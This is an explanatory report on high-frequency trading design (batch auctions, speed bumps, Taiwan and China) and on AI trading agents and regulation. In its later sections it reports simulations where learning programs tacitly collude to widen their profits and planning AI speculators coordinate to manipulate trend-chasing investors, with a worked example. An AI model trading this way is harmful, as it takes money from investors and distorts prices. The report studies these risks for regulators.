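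Someone who bought at $17 would have kept their shares. A buyer during the crash couldn't know what the cutoff price for keeping shares would be, which was a reason to stay out of the market just when buyers were needed.

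## Would a different market design end the race?

Batch auctions, which execute all the orders from a short interval together, would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless. It is less certain that they would lower investors' trading costs. Taiwan's stock exchange, the only large one that used such auctions all day, stopped using them in 2020, and studies disagree about the effects of the change. Batching probably wouldn't prevent crashes. The market rules discussed here apply to every message, whatever kind of program sent it, but the theory behind them concerns programs that follow fixed rules.

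### One auction, step by step

*A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) sets out the rules for frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for an interval such as 100 milliseconds, during which traders can change or withdraw their orders but can't see anyone else's new ones. It then executes all trades at the single price where supply meets demand. Orders that don't trade carry over to the next auction.

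Suppose six orders arrive within one interval:

| Trader | Arrival | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 ms | Buy 300 shares at $10.02 or less |
| B | 20 ms | Sell 200 at $9.99 or more |
| C | 41 ms | Buy 300 at $10.01 or less |
| D | 65 ms | Sell 300 at $10.00 or more |
| E | 80 ms | Sell 400 at $10.03 or more |
| F | 97 ms | Buy 100 at $10.01 or less |

At $10.01, buyers want 700 shares and sellers offer 500. At $10.02, buyers want only 300. Supply and demand therefore cross at $10.01, and 500 shares trade at that price. A gets all 300 shares because A was willing to pay more. C and F share the other 200 in proportion to their order sizes, so C gets 150 and F gets 50.

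F's order arrived 56 milliseconds after C's, which made no difference. In a continuous order book, C would have bought all 200 shares and F none. However, an order left over from an earlier auction does go ahead of a newer one at the same price.

The rules matter most when a quote goes stale. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell 500 shares at $10.01, and halfway through the interval, news raises the share's value to $10.10. In a continuous market, the fastest sniper would buy all 500 and make $45. In the auction, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel, which is plenty of time for a program.

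If the market maker still fails to cancel, the snipers have to compete on price. Two snipers who each bid $10.09 for 500 shares push the price up to that level, and the market maker loses $5 instead of $45. This second protection works only with at least two snipers, since a lone sniper has no reason to bid so high.

### The race to beat the deadline

Speed would keep some value. If news arrives just before the interval ends, a fast sniper's order may make the deadline when a slower market maker's cancellation doesn't. This happens only when the time left is enough for the sniper but too short for the market maker. If news is equally likely at any moment, the share of news that gives the sniper this chance is:

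sniper's lead ÷ length of the interval

In the 2015 London races, the winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average. The table shows how often a lead of that size would matter.

| Interval | Share of news for which the lead matters | Average wait for an investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 7.9% | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.79% | 5 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.079% | 50 milliseconds |
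| 5 seconds | 0.0016% | 2.5 seconds |

In a continuous market, a firm with this speed advantage wins every race. If the market instead held auctions every 100 milliseconds, the advantage would matter for only about one in 1,270 pieces of news, so firms would have little reason to pay for it.

Batching protects market makers less well against traders who know something that isn't public yet. *Beyond the Frequency Wall* (Haas et al.) finds that quotes can still go stale if the auction takes place before the news comes out, and better-informed fast traders may snipe them. Longer intervals between auctions help until the drop in trading by impatient investors cancels out the gain.

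### Speed bumps

A speed bump keeps continuous trading but delays messages. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of fibre that Johnson says is 38 miles long. Light needs about 306 microseconds to travel that far through glass, so the rest of the delay presumably comes from equipment and other cables.

IEX delays everyone's messages equally, so the delay doesn't change who wins a race for an ordinary quote. A sniper who would have beaten the market maker's cancellation by 10 microseconds still does. The delay protects pegged orders, which the exchange itself reprices when prices elsewhere change. IEX's computer receives those price changes without the delay, so it can reprice a pegged order before a sniper's message gets through the coil.

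Delaying only the orders that take liquidity protects market makers directly. If snipers have to wait 350 microseconds and cancellations don't, a market maker is safe as long as it reacts less than 350 microseconds after the fastest sniper. That margin would have been enough in many London races, but the slower market makers there rarely tried to cancel. The delay hurts investors, because a market maker that sees prices move elsewhere can withdraw its offer while their orders are waiting.

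American regulators have been more willing to accept equal delays than unequal ones. The SEC allowed IEX's delay in 2016. In February 2020 it rejected a plan by Cboe to delay only liquidity-taking orders on one of its exchanges, because Cboe had not shown that the rule would avoid unfair discrimination. Later that year the SEC let IEX offer an order whose price adjusts automatically when the exchange's software predicts a price change. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, challenged that decision, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022.

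How a delay affects trading costs seems to depend on who is slowed. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites an American study in which trading costs fell by 2.6 per cent when bad weather disrupted some latency arbitrage, and a Swedish study in which they fell by 2 per cent when market makers got faster connections. In Japan, a faster exchange system cut costs by 10 per cent. These findings therefore don't show that slowing everyone down helps investors.

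Some rules meant to slow trading could make sniping worse. Budish gives the example of minimum resting times, which force traders to leave an order in the book for a set period. A market maker could not cancel or change a stale quote until that period ended.

Another design sells the first place in the queue. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* studies Timeboost, a scheme on the Arbitrum blockchain in which traders submit sealed bids for a head start and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The auction could replace some spending on faster equipment, but it probably wouldn't narrow the spread much, because somebody would still be first to trade against stale quotes.

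### The cost of waiting

The main argument against batching is that no trades can occur between auctions, so no new prices can form. Aldridge bases this partly on a 2017 paper in which Du and Zhu calculate how often a market should trade. If news comes on a schedule, as quarterly results do, the best frequency matches the schedule. If it comes at random times, the market should trade far more often than news arrives, because traders otherwise have to wait before they can respond.

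This argument is strong against one auction a minute but weaker against ten a second. If important news arrives about once a minute, roughly as often as races occurred in the largest London shares, ten auctions a second would be about 600 auctions for each piece of news.

Aldridge also relies on her own model, from *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), which ranks batch auctions below both ordinary exchanges and dark pools (venues that hide their order books). In her simulation, traders' total gains are 52 per cent higher on an ordinary exchange than in batch auctions, partly because urgent traders wait half an interval on average. The model seems to leave out the losses to snipers that batching is meant to prevent, so it doesn't show whether preventing them is worth the wait. Most investors wouldn't notice a wait of 50 milliseconds, but it could matter to a firm that has bought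 in one market and needs to sell immediately in another.

### What happened in Taiwan

Budish, Cramton and Shim claim that batching would narrow spreads and make order books deeper. No major exchange appears to have tried it with intervals of a fraction of a second. The best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had held an auction every five seconds, an interval 50 times as long as the 100 milliseconds in the example above.

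Indriawan and colleagues studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies. The change came just as the pandemic was unsettling markets, so they compared each share with a similar one in South Korea, which had no such change. Their main results also leave out February to April.

| Average, in basis points | With auctions | With continuous trading | Change after adjusting for Korea and other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
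| Market makers' losses as prices moved against them | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| What market makers kept | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total cost to investors | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

Market makers' losses rose, as the theory predicts, but investors paid only slightly more because market makers also kept less for profits and other costs. The figures cover a purchase and a later sale, so buying $10,000 of shares cost about $11.20 before the change and about 57 cents more after it, a rise of 5.1 per cent.

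The extra cost fell mainly on the shares that traded most. In the least-traded third of the sample, market makers' losses rose less and the total cost didn't change. Some measures of price accuracy improved, while others got worse or stayed the same.

The 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang is more favourable to continuous trading, and found the largest gains among small and medium-sized companies. Aldridge adds that those companies' share prices rose more than expected, which suggests that investors valued the change. Indriawan and colleagues looked only at large companies, so their results conflict less with those of Lee, Riccò and Wang than they seem to. Together, the two studies suggest that continuous trading helps most where trading is thin and snipers have less to gain.

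Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) is more positive still. It reports that spreads narrowed and the order book became more than twice as deep, while Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and slightly less depth. The depth results may differ partly because Indriawan and colleagues counted only the shares on offer at the best prices. Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, so the independent study deserves more weight.

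An earlier change in Taiwan shows that the length of the interval between auctions matters too. The exchange shortened it from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better overall. This supports more frequent auctions, but can't show whether auctions every 100 milliseconds would be better than continuous trading.

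### Europe's borrowed prices

Several European venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after the EU limited trading in dark pools. ESMA reviewed them in 2019 and, according to Aldridge, found that 99.9 per cent of orders in them were pegged to prices set elsewhere. About 80 per cent traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread.

These auctions therefore provide little evidence of how well batching would find prices if it replaced continuous trading. They may still protect the people who use them. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links them to smaller losses for market makers, although the limits on dark pools harmed liquidity more than the auctions helped it.

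### Would batching prevent crashes?

Budish, Cramton and Shim expect deeper order books to make mini flash crashes less likely. They also think a fixed interval would make exchanges and trading programs more reliable, because programs would have time to process each set of prices and firms would have less reason to sacrifice safety checks for speed. Budish points to the bond market's sudden swing on 15 October 2014, when a state-of-the-art exchange system fell 65 milliseconds behind.

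Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, tested how batch auctions would affect crashes by taking orders from a continuous market and matching them in auctions. With one auction a second, trades and prices were nearly the same as in the continuous market, so an interval of 100 milliseconds would probably make little difference. With one auction a minute, crashes were much less severe, presumably because more buyers arrived in time to trade in the same auction as the sellers. However, the test assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under different rules, which is unlikely.

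The thin order book from the beginning shows why a short interval isn't enough. In a batch auction, all 2,000 of the investor's shares, not just the last 800, would sell at $9.00, the price needed to find the last buyer. The investor would get $18,000 instead of $19,030 unless other buyers arrived in the same interval. If batching attracted more market makers, the book might be less thin, but nobody has shown that they would stay during a panic. In Ge and Yang's model (*Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction*, 2025), batching improves liquidity but makes prices more volatile.

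Batching also wouldn't have stopped Knight Capital's faulty router or Citigroup's mistaken sale. Both programs traded for many minutes, and each could have sent its orders to the next auction. Firms would still need limits on their own orders, and exchanges would still need price bands.

### Why exchanges have little reason to change

An exchange that ended the races could lose trading fees as well as its income from selling speed. Races made up about a fifth of trading in the largest London shares, so up to a fifth of the volume in those shares could disappear unless new business replaced it.

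Taiwan's experience also gives exchanges a reason to prefer continuous trading, since they benefit from more trading even when investors pay more for each trade. The Taiwan Stock Exchange reports that the value of trading rose by more than 80 per cent after the switch. The pandemic may explain some of that increase, but Indriawan and colleagues also found higher volume and think latency arbitrage was a likely cause.

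The same study reports that by 2021 Cboe was the only American exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions. It planned to hold them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. This arrangement would protect Cboe's existing business but leave the continuous order book open to sniping.

Regulators could order a change, but Budish describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which they want strong evidence first, and somebody has to try the design to produce that evidence. He proposed a pilot in part of the market for US government bonds.

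### China moves the servers

In January 2026 China appeared to take a more direct approach by removing fast traders' computers from exchanges' data centres. Bloomberg's *China clamping down on high-speed traders, removing data servers* reported that futures exchanges in Shanghai and Guangzhou had ordered brokers to move their clients' servers out. Reuters' *China curbs ‘flash boys’ access to exchange data, sources say* (2026) reported a similar request from the securities regulator.

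Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but later coverage supports them. Risk.net's *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban* describes brokers hurrying to comply with new exchange guidelines. They expected little disruption to the market. According to Finance Magnates' *China to Squeeze HFTs out of Exchange Data Centers*, the authorities are also adding a fixed delay to outside connections.

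The race seems to have moved outside the exchange. Yicai Global's *Server Rack Rents Near Shanghai Stock Exchange Surge as Quants Scramble* reports that firms are competing for space near the exchange's data centre, and that landlords charge more for closer sites. A fixed delay that is the same for everyone doesn't remove the advantage of being closer.

Moving the servers could make access less equal. Each kilometre of fibre adds about 5 microseconds, so a firm 2 kilometres from the exchange is about 40 microseconds ahead of one 10 kilometres away. That gap is far bigger than the one between two racks in the same data centre.

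## What changes when trading programs learn or reason?

Few financial firms let AI agents trade without a person's approval, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, where programs have gone wrong without a bug like the one at Knight Capital. Agents trained by trial and error have earned collusive profits without communicating, and have all pulled their money out of a sound fund. Programs built on large language models (LLMs) avoided that mistake but often couldn't coordinate.

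An LLM agent can plan and carry out a series of actions, such as researching a company and then trading its shares.

### What firms have deployed

The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the FCA and published in October. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

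Only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy, about two firms if the base is the same 105. Law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), adds that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned deployments.

These are percentages of firms, not of trades. A bank that let an agent execute half its orders would count the same as a small broker whose agent traded once a month. The firms also reported on themselves, and the results describe only those that took part. The survey therefore suggests that autonomous trading by agents is rare among British firms, but can't show how much the agents trade or how fast.

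Large American firms appear to be just as cautious. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself.

HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 per cent of the institutions surveyed by Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026 used AI agents, and another 25 per cent were testing them. Some of the uses were related to trading. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy. The British figure of 2 per cent is much lower, probably because the surveys define autonomy differently. For example, an agent that sorts emails without asking has some autonomy, but not broad autonomy.

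Surveys of agents may also miss simpler learning programs. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*).

### Why LLM agents don't race

Fast firms win or lose races by microseconds. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model. At 1,000 tokens a second, a one-token answer would take a millisecond, and an answer preceded by 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take two seconds.

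A simpler trained program could be much faster. Some learning agents store what they have learned in a small table, and a chip could look up the right action almost immediately. Training is slow, but the firm can do it in advance.

An LLM agent could still affect fast trading by writing the fast programs' code, choosing which shares they trade, or setting the price move at which they cancel their offers. British firms are already willing to use agents for coding, according to Lewis Silkin. If an agent introduces a mistake, a fast program can repeat it thousands of times before anyone checks.

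The other likely use of LLM agents is trading on news. An agent that takes two seconds to read a central bank statement is far too slow to win a race between Chicago and New Jersey, but it is faster than any person reading the same statement. If many firms use such agents, the agents could all start selling within the same few seconds.

### How Q-learning works

The main experiments on learning agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation, and the score estimates how much the action will earn. In every round, the program:

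1. looks up the current situation in the table
2. usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes takes a random one to explore
3. receives a payoff
4. moves the score of that action part of the way towards the payoff

In its simplest form, the last step is:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff

The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest result counts. With an α of 0.1, an old score of 1.00 and a payoff of 2.00 give a new score of 1.10. The program updates only the score of the action it took, so a score that is too low can stay too low for a long time.

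### A run on a sound fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested whether this kind of learning could cause a run on an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty are programs that choose whether to redeem their share now for $1 or stay until later, while the other 20 always stay. The fund loses money when it sells assets in a hurry, so it must sell $1.25 of assets for each $1 it pays out.

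If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

θ measures the strength of the fund's investments, and the experiments used values from 0.4 to 1. The table shows the payoff from staying in the two extreme cases.

| Strength of the fund (θ) | Payoff if nobody else redeems | Payoff if the other 29 programs redeem | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | $0.90 | $0.59 | Redeem |
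| 0.60 | $1.20 | $0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | $1.60 | $1.05 | Stay |

Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning programs 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each. The programs left weak funds and stayed in strong ones, as they should. In the middle range, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin would behave the same way.

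The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund's investments now paid the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average should make the same choices as before. The Q-learning programs instead redeemed from much stronger funds than before, switching to staying only at a θ of about 0.85. At 0.80 they redeemed even though staying would have earned more on average whatever the others did.

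Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. With θ at 0.80 and α at 0.1, it could happen like this:

1. Every program stays, and the score for staying settles around its average payoff of 1.60. The score for redeeming is 1.00.
2. The fund defaults and pays nothing, so the score for staying falls to 1.44.
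3. Four more defaults in a row reduce it to 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and finally 0.94.
4. Redeeming now has the higher score, so the program redeems and receives exactly $1 each time.
5. The score for staying remains at 0.94 unless the program happens to try staying again.

The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but a long training run gives them many opportunities to occur. Meanwhile, the programs explored less and less, choosing at random about 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds and less than 1 per cent of the time at the end.

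Each program that redeems also lowers the payoff from staying for the rest. Once the other 29 redeem, staying pays only $1.05 on average, so a program that tries staying again is unlikely to switch back to it.

The size of the possible loss strongly affects whether the programs redeem. When a default paid $0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the point at which they switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only delayed the run. When Anand and colleagues let the fund run out of cash, so that late redeemers could also get nothing, the programs redeemed from even stronger funds.

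### Why LLM agents disagreed

The same researchers gave the fund problem to LLM agents. They sent the same description to DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model from 2025, in 30 separate requests, one for each investor, with its randomness setting at zero. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so they could check how it had reached its decision.

Default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated average payoffs from the description and had no bad outcomes to learn from. The agents also agreed with each other when the fund was clearly weak or strong.

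At values of θ in between, the answers were split between staying and redeeming. At a θ of 0.55, staying pays more only if no more than 13 others redeem. The reasoning usually included about the right number, but the assumptions about what the others would do differed. Some answers were to stay, on the assumption that everyone would choose what was best for the group. Others were to redeem, either on the assumption that the rest were equally likely to stay or redeem, or to prepare for the worst case.

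The agents coordinated better when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. In all 30 answers, the agents then assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold. In one test, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, only because their estimates differed. The total number of redemptions closely matched the prediction from economic theory.

Small changes in wording also affected how many agents redeemed. Fewer did when the description didn't mention a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious, though they didn't test this directly.

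This makes LLM agents harder to predict than Q-learning programs, which behaved consistently across training runs. However, the experiment used only one model, and others might reason differently.

### Collusion without communication

Learning can also lead programs to an outcome that benefits them and harms everyone else. Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which several Q-learning programs know exactly what an asset will be worth at the end of each round. Some of the other traders trade at random, while the rest buy when the price looks low and sell when it looks high. A market maker sees the total flow of orders and sets the price.

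An informed program makes money by buying below the true value, but its own buying pushes the price up, so several programs would gain by holding back. For example, suppose a share costs $10.00 and two programs know it is worth $11.20. The price rises 5 cents for every 1,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

| Shares A buys | Shares B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
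| 8,000 | 8,000 | $10.80 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | $10.60 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| 9,000 | 6,000 | $10.75 | $4,050 | $2,700 |

If each program maximises its own profit, both buy 8,000 shares. Each would earn more if both bought 6,000, but then either could gain by buying 9,000 instead. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one over speed. When both buy only 6,000, the price ends further from the true value, so people who sell to them get a worse deal.

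In the simulations, the programs learned to hold back anyway. They couldn't send each other messages, and their code contained no instruction to cooperate. Their only inputs were the last price, the last true value and the current true value. Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned this in two ways.

The first resembles a deal with a punishment. The score in this version of Q-learning includes future profits:

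new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

The factor ρ sets how much later profits count in the program's learning, so the program can learn that trading too aggressively now leads to a worse situation later. In the example, a final price of $10.75 instead of $10.60 shows that somebody bought too much. The programs keep holding back after a moderate price move, but after an unusually large one they all trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the extra profit.

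The programs arrive at this by trial and error, without planning it. At first they trade aggressively, because that works well against rivals that are still acting at random. Once they all do it, profits shrink and the scores for aggressive trading fall. The programs still try other trades occasionally, and they learn that smaller ones earn more after a moderate price move. Smaller trades also make moderate price moves more common, so the pattern reinforces itself.

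This works only if the price reveals what the others did. If random traders often move the price by 50 cents, nobody can notice an extra 15 cents.

Programs in noisy markets still ended up holding back, but the cause was a learning error much like the hot stove effect. A large order sometimes loses a lot of money because random traders happen to buy at the same time. The program then gives large orders a low score and stops trying them. When a large order does well by luck, its score becomes too high, but the program keeps using it and soon corrects the mistake. Over time, unlucky losses eliminate most large orders, so the program places mostly small ones.

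Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The table shows how each responded to changes in the market.

| Change | Effect on collusion through punishment | Effect on collusion through learning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer informed programs | More | More |
| Less random trading | More | Less |
| Programs value future profits more | More | Little effect |

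The second row poses a problem for regulators, because making prices less noisy would weaken one mechanism but strengthen the other. Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant lower liquidity and less accurate prices.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to imply a secret agreement and wrongdoing. He is right that the programs had no agreement. Dou and colleagues use the word for an outcome in which traders earn more than competition would allow, and in which any one of them could gain in the short run by deviating. Other economists would not count the learning error as collusion either, but the people trading against the programs lose the same amount whether or not it is called collusion.

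Whether this behavior is called collusion does matter in competition cases, because courts look for communication or shared intent, and these programs leave no evidence of either. The programs also cause no crash, so there may be nothing to prompt an investigation.

### Exploiting investors who chase trends

In more recent work, Dou and Goldstein study programs that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports their finding that informed AI speculators coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. According to 凤凰网, the programs coordinated in simulations without communicating, by repeatedly responding to one another's trades.

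An invented example shows how manipulation of this kind can pay. Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and every 1,000 shares traded move the price by 5 cents:

1. A program buys 2,000 shares at an average of $10.05, which pushes the price up to $10.10.
2. Trend-chasing investors see the rise and buy 6,000 shares at an average of $10.25. The price reaches $10.40.
3. The program sells its 2,000 shares at an average of $10.35 and makes $600.
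4. The price falls back to $10.00, and the trend-chasers have lost $1,500.

The first step makes sense only to a program that looks ahead, since it involves paying more than the share is worth.

The scheme also depends on other informed traders not selling early. Any of them could sell at $10.10, knowing the share is worth $10.00, and stop the rise before the trend-chasers noticed it. If they all learn to wait, nobody corrects the price. This could be more dangerous than the collusion in the earlier experiments, because it moves prices away from their true value instead of merely slowing their approach to it.

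### How far do the simulations carry over to real markets?

The simulations show what such programs can learn, but they don't show that any program has colluded or caused a run in a real market. One reason for doubt is the length of training. The 500,000 rounds in the fund experiment would take nearly 2,000 years at one round per trading day, about five years at one a minute, and about a month at one a second. It is therefore much more plausible that fast programs could learn this way through live trading than that slow ones could, though the market would still have to stay fairly stable.

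A firm could instead train its program in a simulator, but what the program learns against simulated rivals might not work against real ones.

The simulated markets also don't let new firms enter. In a real market, another firm could enter and take the profit that colluding programs leave behind. Dou and colleagues find that collusion weakens as the number of informed programs rises. Collusion is most likely to be a problem where only a few firms can compete, as on the microwave route between Chicago and New Jersey.

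In each experiment, all the learning agents used the same method. Anand and colleagues suggest testing mixed groups next, such as Q-learning programs and LLM agents investing in the same fund. Real markets would contain both, along with people and fixed-rule programs.

The collusion result looks more robust than the run. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a wide range of settings, although their working paper had not been peer reviewed. Anand and colleagues also cite studies in which more advanced learning programs and LLMs learned to collude. The run, by contrast, depended on large losses and on programs that gradually stopped exploring. A firm that knew about the hot stove effect could test for it before letting a program handle money.

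### Would shared models make everyone sell at once?

Another worry is that many firms will rely on the same few models. In the October survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems firms considered most important. The three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54 per cent of the relationships firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems well, 凤凰网 reports.

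Suppose ten firms each use a model to read a central bank statement, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of misreading it and selling $10 million of bonds. If the models make their mistakes independently, one firm sells on average, and the chance that all ten sell is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten firms use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each, they have a 10 per cent chance of selling $100 million together. Mistaken sales average $10 million in both cases, but only the second is likely to cause a crash.

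Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same trade. In the fund experiment, thirty copies of one model received the same description and still disagreed when the right choice depended on what the others chose. But the copies agreed when the fund was clearly weak, which is when a rush to sell would do the most damage. They also reasoned alike once they had slightly different private estimates, and real firms usually have slightly different information too.

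Danielsson and Uthemann, cited by Anand and colleagues, argue that AI's speed and reliance on common data can make the move from calm to crisis more sudden.

### What regulators propose

The Bank of England has grown more worried about AI agents during 2026. In a speech on 29 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), its deputy governor for financial stability warned that AI capabilities seemed to be improving faster and that central banks should prepare for more surprises. According to *Agents of Change, Indeed*, an opinion blog post by rationals, she also suggested that regulators consider market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for a crash caused by faulty AI models. She thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does.

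Market-wide halts already stop trading after a large fall, whatever caused it. A kill switch designed for AI could act sooner, or stop only the programs at fault, but somebody would first have to work out which orders came from a faulty model. Knight's staff couldn't find the source of the bad orders inside their own firm in 45 minutes, and a regulator would face the same problem across a whole market.

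To inform such a decision, Anand and colleagues recommend that firms tell regulators which types of AI they use and how they trained them, since a market full of Q-learning programs may fail differently from one full of LLM agents. They also favour trading halts that work regardless of the type of program. Halts seem the safer priority, because a halt based on prices still works when the regulator's information is out of date.

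In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of interacting agents. It linked agents' growing abilities to cyber and operational risks, and to financial firms' dependence on the same technologies and suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had called for tighter safeguards on AI agents in June, according to rationals.

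Many firms agree that a person can't check every action. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. According to HK01, Hong Kong's regulator similarly wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, and doesn't require human approval of every output.

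The FCA plans to rely on existing rules that make senior managers answerable for wrongdoing. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, points to these rules in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) and says the main new risk is how fast AI agents can act. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which looks at AI in consumer finance, warns that the danger shifts from single firms to the whole system as agents take on more decisions. Holding one firm's managers responsible won't help much with harm that occurs even when every firm's agent behaves reasonably on its own.

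The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500. Near misses came before the large failures at both Knight and Citigroup.

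## Should fast trading systems count as an AI safety concern?

Fast trading systems are worth studying in AI safety, mainly because they help us understand what happens in other systems when competing firms automate decisions and their programs affect each other faster than people can check. We can learn much less from them about AI that might pursue goals nobody gave it, because most high-frequency trading (HFT) programs follow fixed rules.

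There are three separate questions here: whether HFT is AI, whether it is dangerous, and whether it teaches anything about AI. In *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines far more capable than people, Bostrom (2014) lists automated trading among the uses of AI. He calls the threat from the programs in the 2010 crash "fundamentally different" from the threat his book is about, but he thinks the crash holds useful lessons.

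### Is high-frequency trading AI?

Bostrom says there is no sharp line between AI and other software. He prefers to distinguish programs that handle one narrow kind of task from programs that can solve many kinds of problems, and by that standard HFT programs are narrow AI at most. He also says the programs involved in the 2010 crash were not particularly intelligent.

Another test is whether a program changes its own strategy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, calls agents that do this adaptive. The fund company's program in 2010 was not adaptive, because it sold faster as trading volume rose but never changed its rule. A Q-learning program is adaptive because it keeps updating the scores it uses to choose its next action.

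Chesterman (2020) argues in the law paper *Move Fast and Break Things* that many of the changes in the digital economy come from the speed and efficiency of data processing rather than anything like intelligence. If he is right, a fast program with fixed rules can cause some of the same problems as one that learns, which is a reason not to worry too much about the "AI" label.

A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already lists some trading programs under AI risk. Its *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* labels the Bank's 2026 warning an "AI hazard", meaning harm is plausible but has not happened. This is weak support for counting HFT as an AI safety concern, because AI generated the label and the warning was about autonomous AI agents.

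### Firms that slow down lose

Hammond and colleagues argue that competition forces trading firms to use programs much faster than the people overseeing them. They expect similar pressure elsewhere, because an AI system that acts by itself has an advantage over one that waits for a person's approval.

The race for speed is a prisoner's dilemma. In the London races of 2015, the winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds. A firm that added a 10-microsecond safety check to every order would have lost many of the races it won, unless its rivals added the same check.

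Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and one of Hammond's co-authors, has studied trading programs in detail. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, slides for a talk on AI safety, Wellman (2016) asked whether the race for speed makes markets unstable. The answer is still unclear. There is strong evidence that firms race, but neither the fund company in 2010 nor the Citigroup trader in 2022 was competing on speed.

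Knight Capital's 2012 failure fits the argument better. Davey (2017) writes in *The Financial World of AI*, an article based on an interview with Wellman, that Knight was trying out new software to stay competitive. Pressure to have a product ready on a given day is probably closer to what AI companies face than a race over microseconds.

### Programs that work can still fail together

Bostrom's main lesson from the 2010 flash crash is that simple parts can interact in complicated and unexpected ways. The fund company's program and the HFT programs each did what their owners asked, and together they sped up the sale.

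He also points out that a sensible person can build a program on an assumption that usually holds, such as that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, and the program will keep acting on it after it stops being true. A human trader might have wondered why heavy trading came with so little buying, but the program had no instruction to check.

Testing one program at a time may not reveal this kind of failure. If the fund company had tested its program on recordings of earlier trading days, the feedback that mattered in 2010 would never have appeared, no matter how many days it tried, because recorded trades can't react to the program's sales.

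Hammond and colleagues complain that AI developers also test their systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review that also uses the 2010 crash as an example, found no papers from the companies it covered on the safety of multiple interacting AI systems. It adds that this count understates the companies' work, since Google DeepMind has a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems.

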